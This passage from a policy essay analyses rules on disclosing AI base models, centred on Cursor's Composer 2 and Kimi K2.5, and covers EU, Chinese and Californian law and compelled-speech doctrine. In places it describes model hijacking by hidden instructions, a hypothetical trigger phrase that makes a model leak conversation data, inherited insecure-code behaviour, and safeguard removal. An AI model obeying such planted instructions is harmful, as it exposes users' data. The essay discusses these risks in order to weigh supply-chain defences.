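Cursor's chart for Composer 2.5 assigned an equal share of compute to Kimi K2, so *B* comes to about 5.8 × 10²⁴. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold, which suggests Kimi K2.5 doesn't have systemic risk on compute alone. Cursor's contribution to Composer 2 would be three times as much, about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold whether or not Moonshot's share counts.

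These numbers are uncertain because the estimate for *B* leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and Cursor hasn't published the calculation behind its ratio. If the estimate is roughly right, Cursor would have had to notify the Commission and run safety evaluations on Composer 2. It could have argued in its notification that Composer 2 lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the Commission doesn't accept a provider's existing or planned safeguards as grounds for exempting a model.

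The results would go mainly to the Commission, and customers might not see even a summary. Under the code of practice that many large developers have signed, companies publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission promised a cooperative first year, especially for companies that had signed the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

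That last date could matter for Moonshot, which released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5 the following January. If Kimi K2.5 counts as further development of the same model, Moonshot may have until 2027 to complete its documentation. If the 15 trillion extra training tokens make it a new model, the duties applied from the day of release. The later date would not help Cursor, because it is a different provider and released Composer 2 in 2026.

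In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not its documentation duties for general-purpose models.

The guidelines aren't binding. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company above the one-third threshold could argue in court that its modification hadn't significantly changed the model, and a company below it can't be completely sure that its modification won't be judged significant.

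### China's rule on naming the registered model

China already requires apps to name a model publicly, though not always the base model. Under interim rules from 2023, generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and file details with the authorities. A notice of 2 April 2024 from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, also requires apps that are already online to show which filed service they use, with the model's name and filing number, in a prominent place or on the product details page.

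A company that only connects its app to a filed model follows a lighter procedure, called registration, with the regulator's local office. In its notice for 2024, the Cyberspace Administration counted 302 services filed by the end of that year and 105 apps or features registered during it. A travel app that sends its users' questions to Qwen would have to display Qwen's name and number. Users and regulators can look up that number in a public list, which they can't do with a "Built with Llama" label.

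The rule is less useful for fine-tuned models. If a company fine-tunes Qwen and files the result as its own model, its app must display the filed name, but the notice doesn't require the company to say that the model is based on Qwen. If Cursor had filed Composer 2 in China, for example, a product that used it would have to display "Composer 2" but wouldn't have to mention Kimi.

Technical requirements from February 2024, known as TC260-003, came closer to covering lineage. Providers that build on a third party's base model had to use one that had been filed. The document also recommended, but did not require, that services publish information about the base model they use, so the regulator may know a model's base when the public doesn't. The rules also don't apply to tools that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, or to products sold only abroad.

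### California's two disclosure laws

California has separate laws on advanced models and on training data, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers *frontier models*, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

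A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

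SB 53 therefore requires developers to publish some safety results for a substantially modified model, whereas the EU mostly doesn't require publication. But the list of required contents doesn't include the base model, so a developer could publish a complete report on a fine-tuned product without saying which of its earlier models it started from. The Act also doesn't define "substantially", so developers have to judge which updates need a report.

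The Act probably doesn't cover Composer. On the rough estimate above, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in total and Composer 2.5 about 3.8 × 10²⁵, both well under 10²⁶. The Act applies only to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing on the model, so a company that adds a little training to another firm's very large model would seem to fall outside it, even if the total passed 10²⁶. The larger model that Cursor announced with SpaceXAI is the one Cursor model with no outside base to disclose. It has ten times as much total compute, which would be around 4 × 10²⁶ operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5, and the Act would then cover it.

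The other law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, and to anyone who substantially modifies one. This law does define a substantial modification, as a new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and the definition expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. Cursor's training greatly improved Kimi K2.5's results on Cursor's own benchmark, so it would be hard to call the change immaterial.

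The developer must post a summary of its training datasets on its website. The summary includes the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the data is copyrighted or personal, when the developer collected it, and whether it used synthetic data. This would fill in much of the data row, where Cursor's technical report gives little detail. But AB 2013 doesn't require the developer to name the model that generated the synthetic data or the model it started from. The duty concerns data the developer itself used, so Cursor could most naturally read it as excluding the data Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Someone who read the whole summary could then wrongly conclude that Composer 2 learned to program from a few specialised datasets.

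The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security, systems that operate aircraft, and national security systems available only to the federal government. It has no enforcement section, so the state must rely on more general laws, such as the one against unfair business practices. In December 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued to block the law, partly on constitutional grounds.

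### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law in the United States, so new federal rules could override both Californian laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. The order also directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would replace conflicting state rules.

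An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power, and a court can strike one down. Developers therefore couldn't treat the order as permission to ignore SB 53 or AB 2013. For disclosure of lineage, what a national standard required would matter more than whether it overrode state law. A federal rule that copied SB 53's list would still leave out the base model, but one with a field like the EU's would give Americans information that California doesn't now require.

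### What thresholds miss as training becomes more efficient

SB 53 and the EU's rule on systemic risk both use training compute as a stand-in for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to doubt that this still works. He wrote that Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

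If so, models among the most capable in the world fall below California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but SB 53 wouldn't require them for those models or for similar ones from a less forthcoming company. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover many of these models, though it will cover fewer as the same trend continues.

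The one-third ratio stays useful longer than a fixed compute threshold because it doesn't change if better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train the base model and to modify it by the same factor. But it can miss large changes if reinforcement learning becomes more effective per operation, since those changes would then require less added compute.

Kaplan also wrote that outsiders' estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. A downstream developer that relied on such an estimate for its base model would set its own threshold too high. If it believed the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train when the true figure was 4.5 × 10²⁴, it would think it could add up to 3 × 10²⁴ without becoming a provider, when the real limit was 1.5 × 10²⁴. Upstream developers could prevent this mistake by publishing how much compute they used to train the base model.

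### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it makes a company disclose | To whom | Derived products it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 licence | The name "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface | Users | Products below both size thresholds; models trained only on Kimi's outputs; possibly products under a private agreement |
| Kimi K3 licence | The name "Kimi K3" on the user interface | Users | The same, plus any product that uses a certified partner |
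| Llama 4 licence | "Built with Llama", and "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name | The public | None by size, but the version can stay hidden |
| Plain MIT licence | Copyright and permission notices | Anyone who receives a copy | Hosted products |
| Apache 2.0 licence | The licence, existing notices and the fact that files were changed | Anyone who receives a copy | Hosted products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation of the modification | The AI Office, on request; a separate version for companies building on the model | Modifications using a third of the original compute or less; most openly licensed models |
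| EU AI Act, public summary | Training data used in the modification, and the models it depends on | The public | Modifications using a third of the original compute or less |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Notification, safety evaluations and serious incidents | Mainly the Commission | Models below 10²⁵ operations, unless the Commission designates them |
| China's 2024 notice | Name and number of the filed model | Users | The base of any model filed under a new name; products not offered to the Chinese public |
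| California's SB 53 | A transparency report; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | The public | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations; small modifications of another company's frontier model |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the developer's training data | The public | Few products, but it leaves out the base model's name and data |

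## Arguments for requiring disclosure

None of these rules would give a Composer 2 customer the base model's name, a full record of training changes and the safety test results. The four main arguments for requiring companies to disclose more support different disclosures, so someone can accept one argument and reject the others.

### Honest dealing

1. If a company launches a derived model as its own work and doesn't mention a base, many people will believe that it trained the model from scratch.
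2. That belief is false.
3. The belief affects what some buyers and investors decide.
4. A company shouldn't leave people with a false belief that it encouraged and that affects their decisions, if correcting it costs almost nothing.
5. Therefore, the company should name the base model at launch.

The Decoder at first took Composer 2 for Cursor's own model, so launches like this do mislead people. The argument for disclosure also assumes that this false belief affects people's decisions, which is disputed. A programmer who picks Composer 2 wants working code at a good price, and can find out by using the model whether it provides that. Unnamed suppliers are also normal in other trades. Supermarkets sell own-brand biscuits without naming the bakery, and carmakers fit gearboxes made by other firms.

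Own-brand biscuits don't mislead shoppers, who know that supermarkets rarely bake them. Buyers of AI products can't make a similar assumption, because some companies train their own models and others adapt someone else's. Cursor also used the model's origin as a selling point. According to VentureBeat, the company presented Composer 2 at launch as evidence that Cursor was a serious AI research laboratory, not an editor built on another company's model.

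Investors may care less than this suggests. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Cursor's link to Kimi had been public for months by then. However, an acquirer can ask to see a company's records, while ordinary customers and small investors depend on what the company publishes.

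The argument so far shows that companies should name their base models, but not that a law should require it. Part of the case for a law is that current incentives, as VentureBeat points out, reward companies for obscuring a base model, especially a Chinese one. A company that names its base looks less original than rivals that stay silent, even if they have all done the same thing. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage.

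The argument from honest dealing supports disclosing the base model's name and a short outline of the changes. Without the outline, people can underestimate the company's own work, as when Fynn overlooked Cursor's continued pretraining. The argument doesn't support requiring a detailed change record, and it supports publishing safety tests only if the company advertises its product as safe. It is also weak for companies that don't sell AI models, since few people would choose a holiday flat, for example, because of the model that answers the rental company's messages.

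### Inherited flaws

1. A base model can contain a flaw that survives further training.
2. Someone may discover the flaw only after people are using products derived from that base.
3. Those people need to know that their product descends from the base in order to protect themselves.
4. Without lineage records, many of them can't find out.
5. Therefore, developers should record which base they used and give that record to the people who would have to act on it.

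Experiments on jailbreaks and memorised books support the first premise. An invented example shows how the rest of the argument works.

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model called Alder. A second builds a coding model, Birch, on Alder and sells it to a bank and a games studio. A third builds a medical model, Cedar, on Alder and sells it to a hospital. A fourth fine-tunes Cedar into an appointment-booking model, Larch, and sells it to a chain of clinics and an insurer.

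A researcher then discovers that an odd phrase in a document makes Alder copy earlier parts of the conversation into its answer, which could expose passwords or medical details. Fine-tuning Alder on code or medical data would probably not have removed this behaviour, because the phrase would hardly ever appear in that data. Alder's developer posts a public warning but can't contact everyone affected, because anyone could download the weights without giving a name.

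| Customers | Product | Without lineage records | With lineage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and games studio | Birch | Wait for Birch's developer to notice the warning and pass it on | Find Alder in Birch's record and block the phrase the same day |
| Hospital | Cedar | Hears nothing, because Cedar's developer has closed down | Finds Alder in Cedar's record |
| Clinics and insurer | Larch | Hear nothing, because Larch's developer never knew what Cedar was built on | Follow the records from Larch to Cedar to Alder |

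The clinics would be at risk even though nobody had concealed anything from them. The record also has to cover the whole lineage, because if Larch's record names only Cedar, and Cedar has no record, a search for "Alder" finds nothing.

Warnings are less likely to arrive when they have to pass through more companies. Suppose that each handover succeeds in time with probability *p*, independently of the others. A customer who is *n* handovers from Alder's developer then receives the warning with probability

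*p*ⁿ

If *p* is 0.8, the bank has a 64% chance of hearing about the flaw, because the warning has to reach Birch's developer and then the bank. The clinics would have only a 51% chance, even if Cedar's developer were still in business. With lineage records, customers can act on the original warning themselves, so only one handover has to succeed.

The records would also save work for people whose products are unaffected. If each of the five customers uses 20 AI products, they would otherwise have to ask about all 100 to find the five that descend from Alder.

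Lineage records would work much like software bills of materials. Cisco, which sells security products, makes this comparison in a study with the AI company VAIL. Knowing who publishes a model reveals little about its lineage, just as knowing who distributes a program reveals little about its components.

The comparison with software is imperfect, though. A software developer can often replace a faulty component with a corrected version and rebuild the program. To fix a flaw inherited from Alder, Birch's developer would have to repeat its own training on Alder's corrected weights, train the flaw out of Birch or add a filter for it. A derived model may also have lost the flaw during training, so a lineage record can show which products to test but can't confirm that they are faulty.

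An unlisted base model is also harder to detect than an unlisted software component. Cisco compared the weights of models in Nvidia's Nemotron family, and VAIL compared the models' behaviour. Some of these models started from Qwen's weights and others from Nvidia's own or Llama's.

| Method | Models in the catalogue | Qwen's share of the catalogue | Qwen's share of the models closest to Qwen-based Nemotron models |
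|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, comparing weights | 184 | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| VAIL, comparing behaviour | 1,159 | 14.9% | 28.1% |

Both methods detected the connection, since Qwen models appeared among the closest matches nearly twice as often as expected from their share of the catalogue. But more than 70% of the closest matches were not Qwen models. A security team that used these matches to list products affected by a flaw in Qwen would miss some affected products and wrongly include many others. The researchers could check their methods only because Nvidia had published each model's base.

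Disclosure is useful to customers as well as to the vendor. The bank can't retrain Birch, but it can block the phrase, keep confidential documents away from Birch or switch it off, and these may be the most urgent steps. Birch's developer has the weights, so it can test for the flaw and fix it for every customer at once, but it may be slow to admit a flaw that could reduce its sales. Customers also can't assume that a vendor knows its model's lineage, since Larch's developer doesn't.

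A more serious worry is that public records would also give attackers a list of targets. This wouldn't matter much for Alder's flaw, since an attacker could try the phrase on every product, but it could matter for a flaw that takes weeks of preparation to exploit. Developers could reduce the danger by giving lineage records to their customers and to companies that build on their models, without publishing them.

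The argument therefore supports disclosing the exact version of every model in the lineage, though not necessarily to the public. It also supports disclosing any changes to safeguards, which would help customers judge whether a flaw is likely to have survived. Once someone has found a flaw, customers would need the result of a test for it on the derived model, but not the rest of the change record.

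### Origin and security

1. Models from some countries carry security risks that buyers or governments have good reason to avoid.
2. Those risks can persist in a derived model, even if it runs on a domestic server.
3. Buyers and governments can't avoid the risks unless they know which products descend from such models.
4. Therefore, developers should disclose the base model and where it came from.

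The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China made the fullest official version of this argument in a 50-page report published on 20 November. Their Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. They argue that models are even harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

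According to *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, the investigation began in April and covered the models' origin, data and training. The committees collected documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

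Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures wouldn't reveal how much either company uses Chinese models. This supports the premise that buyers and governments can't trace these models without disclosure, but it doesn't show that the models have harmed anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

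Much of the report's other evidence has little to do with which model a product was built on. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models. They also warn that attackers can remove the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu. By the report's figures, spending about $4,400 cut that model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. These may be serious problems, but naming Composer 2's base model would not prevent either of them.

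The report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A coding product like Composer 2 might inherit this behaviour from its base model, and the company selling it might not notice.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations from the chairmen, including a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This ban depends on disclosure of the models a product is built from, because a contractor could otherwise break it by buying an American-branded tool based on a Chinese model.

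The committees also report that Anysphere plans to look into dropping Chinese open-weight models, citing "geopolitical risk". Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no timetable. Still, the plan weakens the objection that buyers care only about performance, because Anysphere can hardly argue that a base model's origin is irrelevant to its customers if it might drop the model over its origin.

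#### US government tests of Chinese models

The strongest evidence that some Chinese models carry extra risk comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek responded to 94% of malicious requests in jailbreaking tests, compared with 8% for American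 models.

Later results were more mixed. In CAISI's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But it was less capable of them than the top American models, scoring 32.2% overall against their average of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). So a model with weak safeguards can still be less useful to an attacker than an American one.

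#### American servers

Many companies point out that using Chinese weights doesn't mean sending data to China. Whoever runs the server controls what leaves it. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers. According to IANS, the committees accept that American hosting makes user data much less likely to go directly to China.

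Moving a model to another server answers the worry about data but doesn't change how the model's weights behave. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself on cloud chips, so its results apply to the weights rather than to a Chinese company's service. If a coding agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, it can leak a customer's passwords from a server in Virginia as easily as from one in Beijing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese systems can embed security weaknesses and political bias abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

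#### Origin as a proxy for risk

The objection that a model's country of origin is a poor proxy for risk is harder to answer. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other Chinese models, and Google's models differ widely in how often they cheat. Cisco argues that country labels can also miss the dependency they are meant to disclose, because a model published by an American company may have Chinese weights, as some of Nvidia's do. A buyer worried about hijacking would learn more from a hijacking test on the finished product than from the base model's country of origin.

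However, knowing the base model can help testers decide what to test. An ordinary coding benchmark is unlikely to mention politically sensitive topics, so it would probably miss the insecure code that the House report describes. A tester who knew the base was one of the affected models could add coding requests that mention those topics.

A base model's origin can also affect whether future versions will be available, which a safety test can't measure. The House Homeland Security Committee's report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Cursor could keep using weights it had already downloaded, but it might not be able to build on the next version.

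A rule could require disclosure only for Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan for companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use these models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage companies from using the models without imposing new restrictions. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

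A rule requiring disclosure only of Chinese base models would inform customers poorly, because a company could avoid the label by switching to an American base model with worse safety results. The stigma of the label would also give companies more reason to hide a Chinese base. A rule covering every base model would reduce the stigma and let buyers outside the United States check for American models too.

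Naming the exact version of the base model is more useful than naming the country it came from, because readers can work out the country from the model but not the reverse. A Composer 2 customer who knew only the model family might mistakenly look up CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a different version. The security argument supports disclosing the exact base model and a safety evaluation of the finished product, including tests for the base model's known weaknesses, but it gives little reason to publish the full record of training changes.

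### Credit and fair comparison

1. People use a model's test scores to judge how skilled its developer is.
2. A derived model's score depends on both the base model and the downstream developer's training.
3. Outsiders can't separate the two without knowing the base and how it scored.
4. Wrong judgements about developers misdirect credit, money and research.
5. Therefore, downstream developers should disclose the base, its scores and what they changed.

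Suppose two companies sell coding models that both score 70 on the same test. One started from a base model that scored 65 and the other from one that scored 40, so they gained 5 and 30 points. The difference may not matter to a programmer who just wants a coding model, but it would matter to a hospital looking for a company to adapt a model to its records, or to a researcher deciding which training method to copy. The gains are an imperfect measure of skill, but they are more informative than two identical scores.

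The same problem can affect comparisons between countries. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If analysts counted Composer 2 as evidence of what American companies can train from scratch, they would underestimate how much the United States depends on Chinese base models.

Licences and reputation already handle much of the credit problem. Moonshot chose to make large products display Kimi K2.5's name, while Alibaba released many Qwen models under terms that let hosted products omit the name. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor, so it's hard to argue that the law should intervene on Moonshot's behalf. Reputation also had some effect on Cursor. Fynn's post received 2.6 million views, Sanger admitted the mistake, and Cursor named the base model at its next launch.

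These remedies are less effective at protecting fair comparison. An upstream developer can give up credit for payment, but rival companies, researchers and customers also rely on the comparison, and they have no say in that agreement. Concern for reputation works only if someone discovers the base model, and Fynn's discovery took some luck.

The argument from fair comparison supports requiring developers to name the base model, publish its scores in the same test set-up and outline the training changes. It is the only one of the four arguments that supports disclosing much of the record of those changes. It supports disclosing safety results only when people want to compare how well developers make their models safe. On its own it is a weak reason for a law, because the people who publish rankings could solve much of the problem themselves, for example by refusing to list a model until its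 developer named the base and submitted both models for testing.

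## Arguments against a requirement, and narrower rules

The three disclosures take very different amounts of work, from writing one line that names the base model to running a full safety evaluation. An objection that is weak against requiring the base model's name can therefore still be a good reason not to require a safety evaluation.

### Burden and missing knowledge

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that disclosure rules are hardest on start-ups. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, a post on the firm's website, reasons roughly as follows:

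1. A company can face penalties for an inaccurate or incomplete disclosure, so it has to pay people to get every detail right.
2. A large company can afford this far more easily than a start-up can.
3. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model also doesn't know how the original developer trained it.
4. Broad disclosure rules therefore weaken small firms against large ones and produce unreliable information.
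5. The law should ask for a short list of facts, and only from the developers of base models.

The second premise is clearly right about safety evaluations. A $100,000 evaluation takes 10% of annual revenue at a start-up that earns $1 million, but 0.01% at a company that earns $1 billion. However, evaluations vary a lot in price. A company could put the 1,100 medical questions from Li and colleagues' study to its own model and have another model grade the answers for perhaps a few tens of dollars in computing. Hiring biologists to try to get weapons advice out of a model costs far more. The burden is a good reason to exempt small firms from expert testing, but not from running a standard set of questions.

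The third premise is true of the base model's training data but not of its name, which a developer knows from loading the weights. Perault accepts that lawmakers could ask downstream developers for facts they know, such as their own location or their model's benchmark scores. By that standard, lawmakers could also ask for the base model's name.

For earlier steps in the lineage, a rule could accept "not known" as an answer and protect developers from penalties for honest mistakes. Similarly, one of California's social media laws required judges setting a penalty to consider whether the company had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply, according to the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

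Perault's alternative is a fact sheet called AI Model Facts. For each new base model, the developer would publish the date the training data ends, the release date, the languages the model supports, where the developer is headquartered, links to the terms of service and possibly scores on well-established benchmarks. The developer would have to correct the sheet if it learned that something important in it was wrong. Companies that fine-tune an open base model would not have to publish one.

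This would do little for a Composer 2 customer. Moonshot would publish a sheet for Kimi K2.5, but the customer wouldn't know to read it unless Cursor named its base model. Some of the sheet's facts might also be wrong for Composer 2, because Cursor's continued pretraining could have added code written after Kimi K2.5's training data ends.

The exemption also doesn't match the argument for it. Perault is concerned about company size, but the exemption depends on whether a company trains its own base model. A company as large as Cursor would be exempt, while a three-person start-up that trained a small model from scratch would have to publish a sheet. A revenue threshold would protect small firms more directly.

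Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in these rules. It invested in Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, which the exemption would cover. It also led the first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab, which trained Inkling from scratch and would have to publish a sheet. The post doesn't mention either investment. These investments are a reason to look closely at who would benefit from the exemption, though they don't make the argument wrong.

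### Trade secrets and stigma

1. A company learns through costly experiments which base suits its product and how best to train it.
2. Competitors who read the results in a disclosure get the benefit without paying for it.
3. Some customers will also reject a good product because of where its base came from.
4. Companies will then experiment less, or choose a worse base with a more acceptable name.
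5. The law should therefore let companies keep this information to themselves.

xAI made the trade-secret argument when it sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they aren't public (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The judge was not persuaded at that stage, partly because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

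The name of a base model is useful to competitors. Cursor compared three models before it picked Kimi K2.5, and a rival that knew the result could skip the comparison, though it would still have to do the training. The name is also hard to keep secret, as Fynn's discovery showed.

The objection is much stronger against a detailed change record. A competitor could copy the details that Cursor left out of its technical report, such as the strength of its effort penalty. A rule could address this by requiring companies to disclose the order of the training stages, the kinds of data and the measured effects, but not exact settings or the names of data suppliers. Safety scores reveal little about how a company trained its model, although a list of successful attacks could help attackers.

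Disclosure can also cause harm when customers, rather than competitors, see the information, because some base models carry a stigma. Suppose one coding product is built on a Chinese base model, runs on American servers and resists hijacking well, while another is built on an American base model and resists hijacking badly. A bank that sees only the names of the base models might choose the second product and be less safe.

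The bank may have other good reasons to care about origin, and a seller isn't a neutral judge of which facts its customers can interpret fairly. Still, the example shows that disclosing the name alone, the cheapest option, creates a risk of unfair judgement that only a more expensive disclosure can remove. Here, publishing hijacking results for both products would correct the bank's mistake. The risk is greater if officials use the label to discourage buyers, which was reportedly the aim of the American plan to make companies disclose Chinese models.

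### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. A company can therefore ask a court to block a law that requires it to publish information about its product. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply.

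*Strict scrutiny* is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws meet this test. The other two tests cover *commercial speech*, roughly, speech that proposes or informs a sale. Under the *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case, the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

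The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements, is the most lenient. The government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass when courts apply this test, so a company challenging one will try to show that the required speech states an opinion, concerns a controversy or isn't commercial.

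#### Two rulings on Californian laws

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of two disclosure laws in 2024. The first ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a children's online safety law that required businesses to report whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The judges reasoned that a business can't estimate this risk without first deciding what content is harmful, and that its answer would be an opinion on a controversial subject. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail it.

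California had argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the judges held that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the information. They also distinguished the reporting requirement from another California rule that requires businesses to count and disclose the privacy requests they receive. They wrote that a requirement to measure and disclose some kinds of risk "might not create a problem".

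Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a law that made social media companies report to the state twice a year. The reports had to cover whether and how each company's terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Omissions could cost up to $15,000 per violation per day. California defended the law as transparency about a product, and the court asked, "transparency into what?" The judges pointed out that customers might also like to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, but a law forcing companies to reveal them wouldn't be regulating commercial speech.

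The judges accepted that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but they objected to making the company explain its views on contested political subjects. They left a lower court to decide what should happen to the rest of the reporting law, including the duty to submit the current terms.

Perault cites both rulings and argues that many proposed AI disclosures would fail for the same reasons. The argument is plausible for rules that make companies speculate about future harm or bias, but the three disclosures considered here differ in how much opinion they involve.

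#### Applying the test to each disclosure

A requirement to name the base model has the best chance of being judged under the lenient test. Saying whether Cursor started from Kimi K2.5's weights, for example, requires no opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have applied that test to labels showing which country meat came from, which is a close parallel.

A company could still argue that the subject is controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices in pregnancy centres because they concerned abortion. Lower courts have since treated scientific disagreement as a controversy too, and struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate. Chinese AI is politically disputed, but a rule that covered every base model would treat "Kimi K2.5" and "Llama 4" alike and wouldn't imply that either was dangerous. A rule limited to Chinese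 models would be easier to challenge, particularly if the required label included a warning.

A record of training changes is also factual, so the main legal risk is its length. A court might find that an outline helps customers but that a full training recipe is unduly burdensome or more extensive than necessary.

Depending on its wording, a safety disclosure can state a fact, such as "The model refused 95 of the 100 requests in this test", or a judgement, such as "The model poses a low risk of catastrophic harm". A law that required the judgement would look more like the one in *NetChoice*. Even a test score can depend on a contested opinion if the testers had to decide what counts as misinformation, though whether a coding agent deleted a file without permission is much less open to dispute. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product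 look harmful, so a company might have some chance of successfully challenging a requirement to disclose even a purely factual failure rate.

#### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continues. In the order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between AI models. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test because he thought the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

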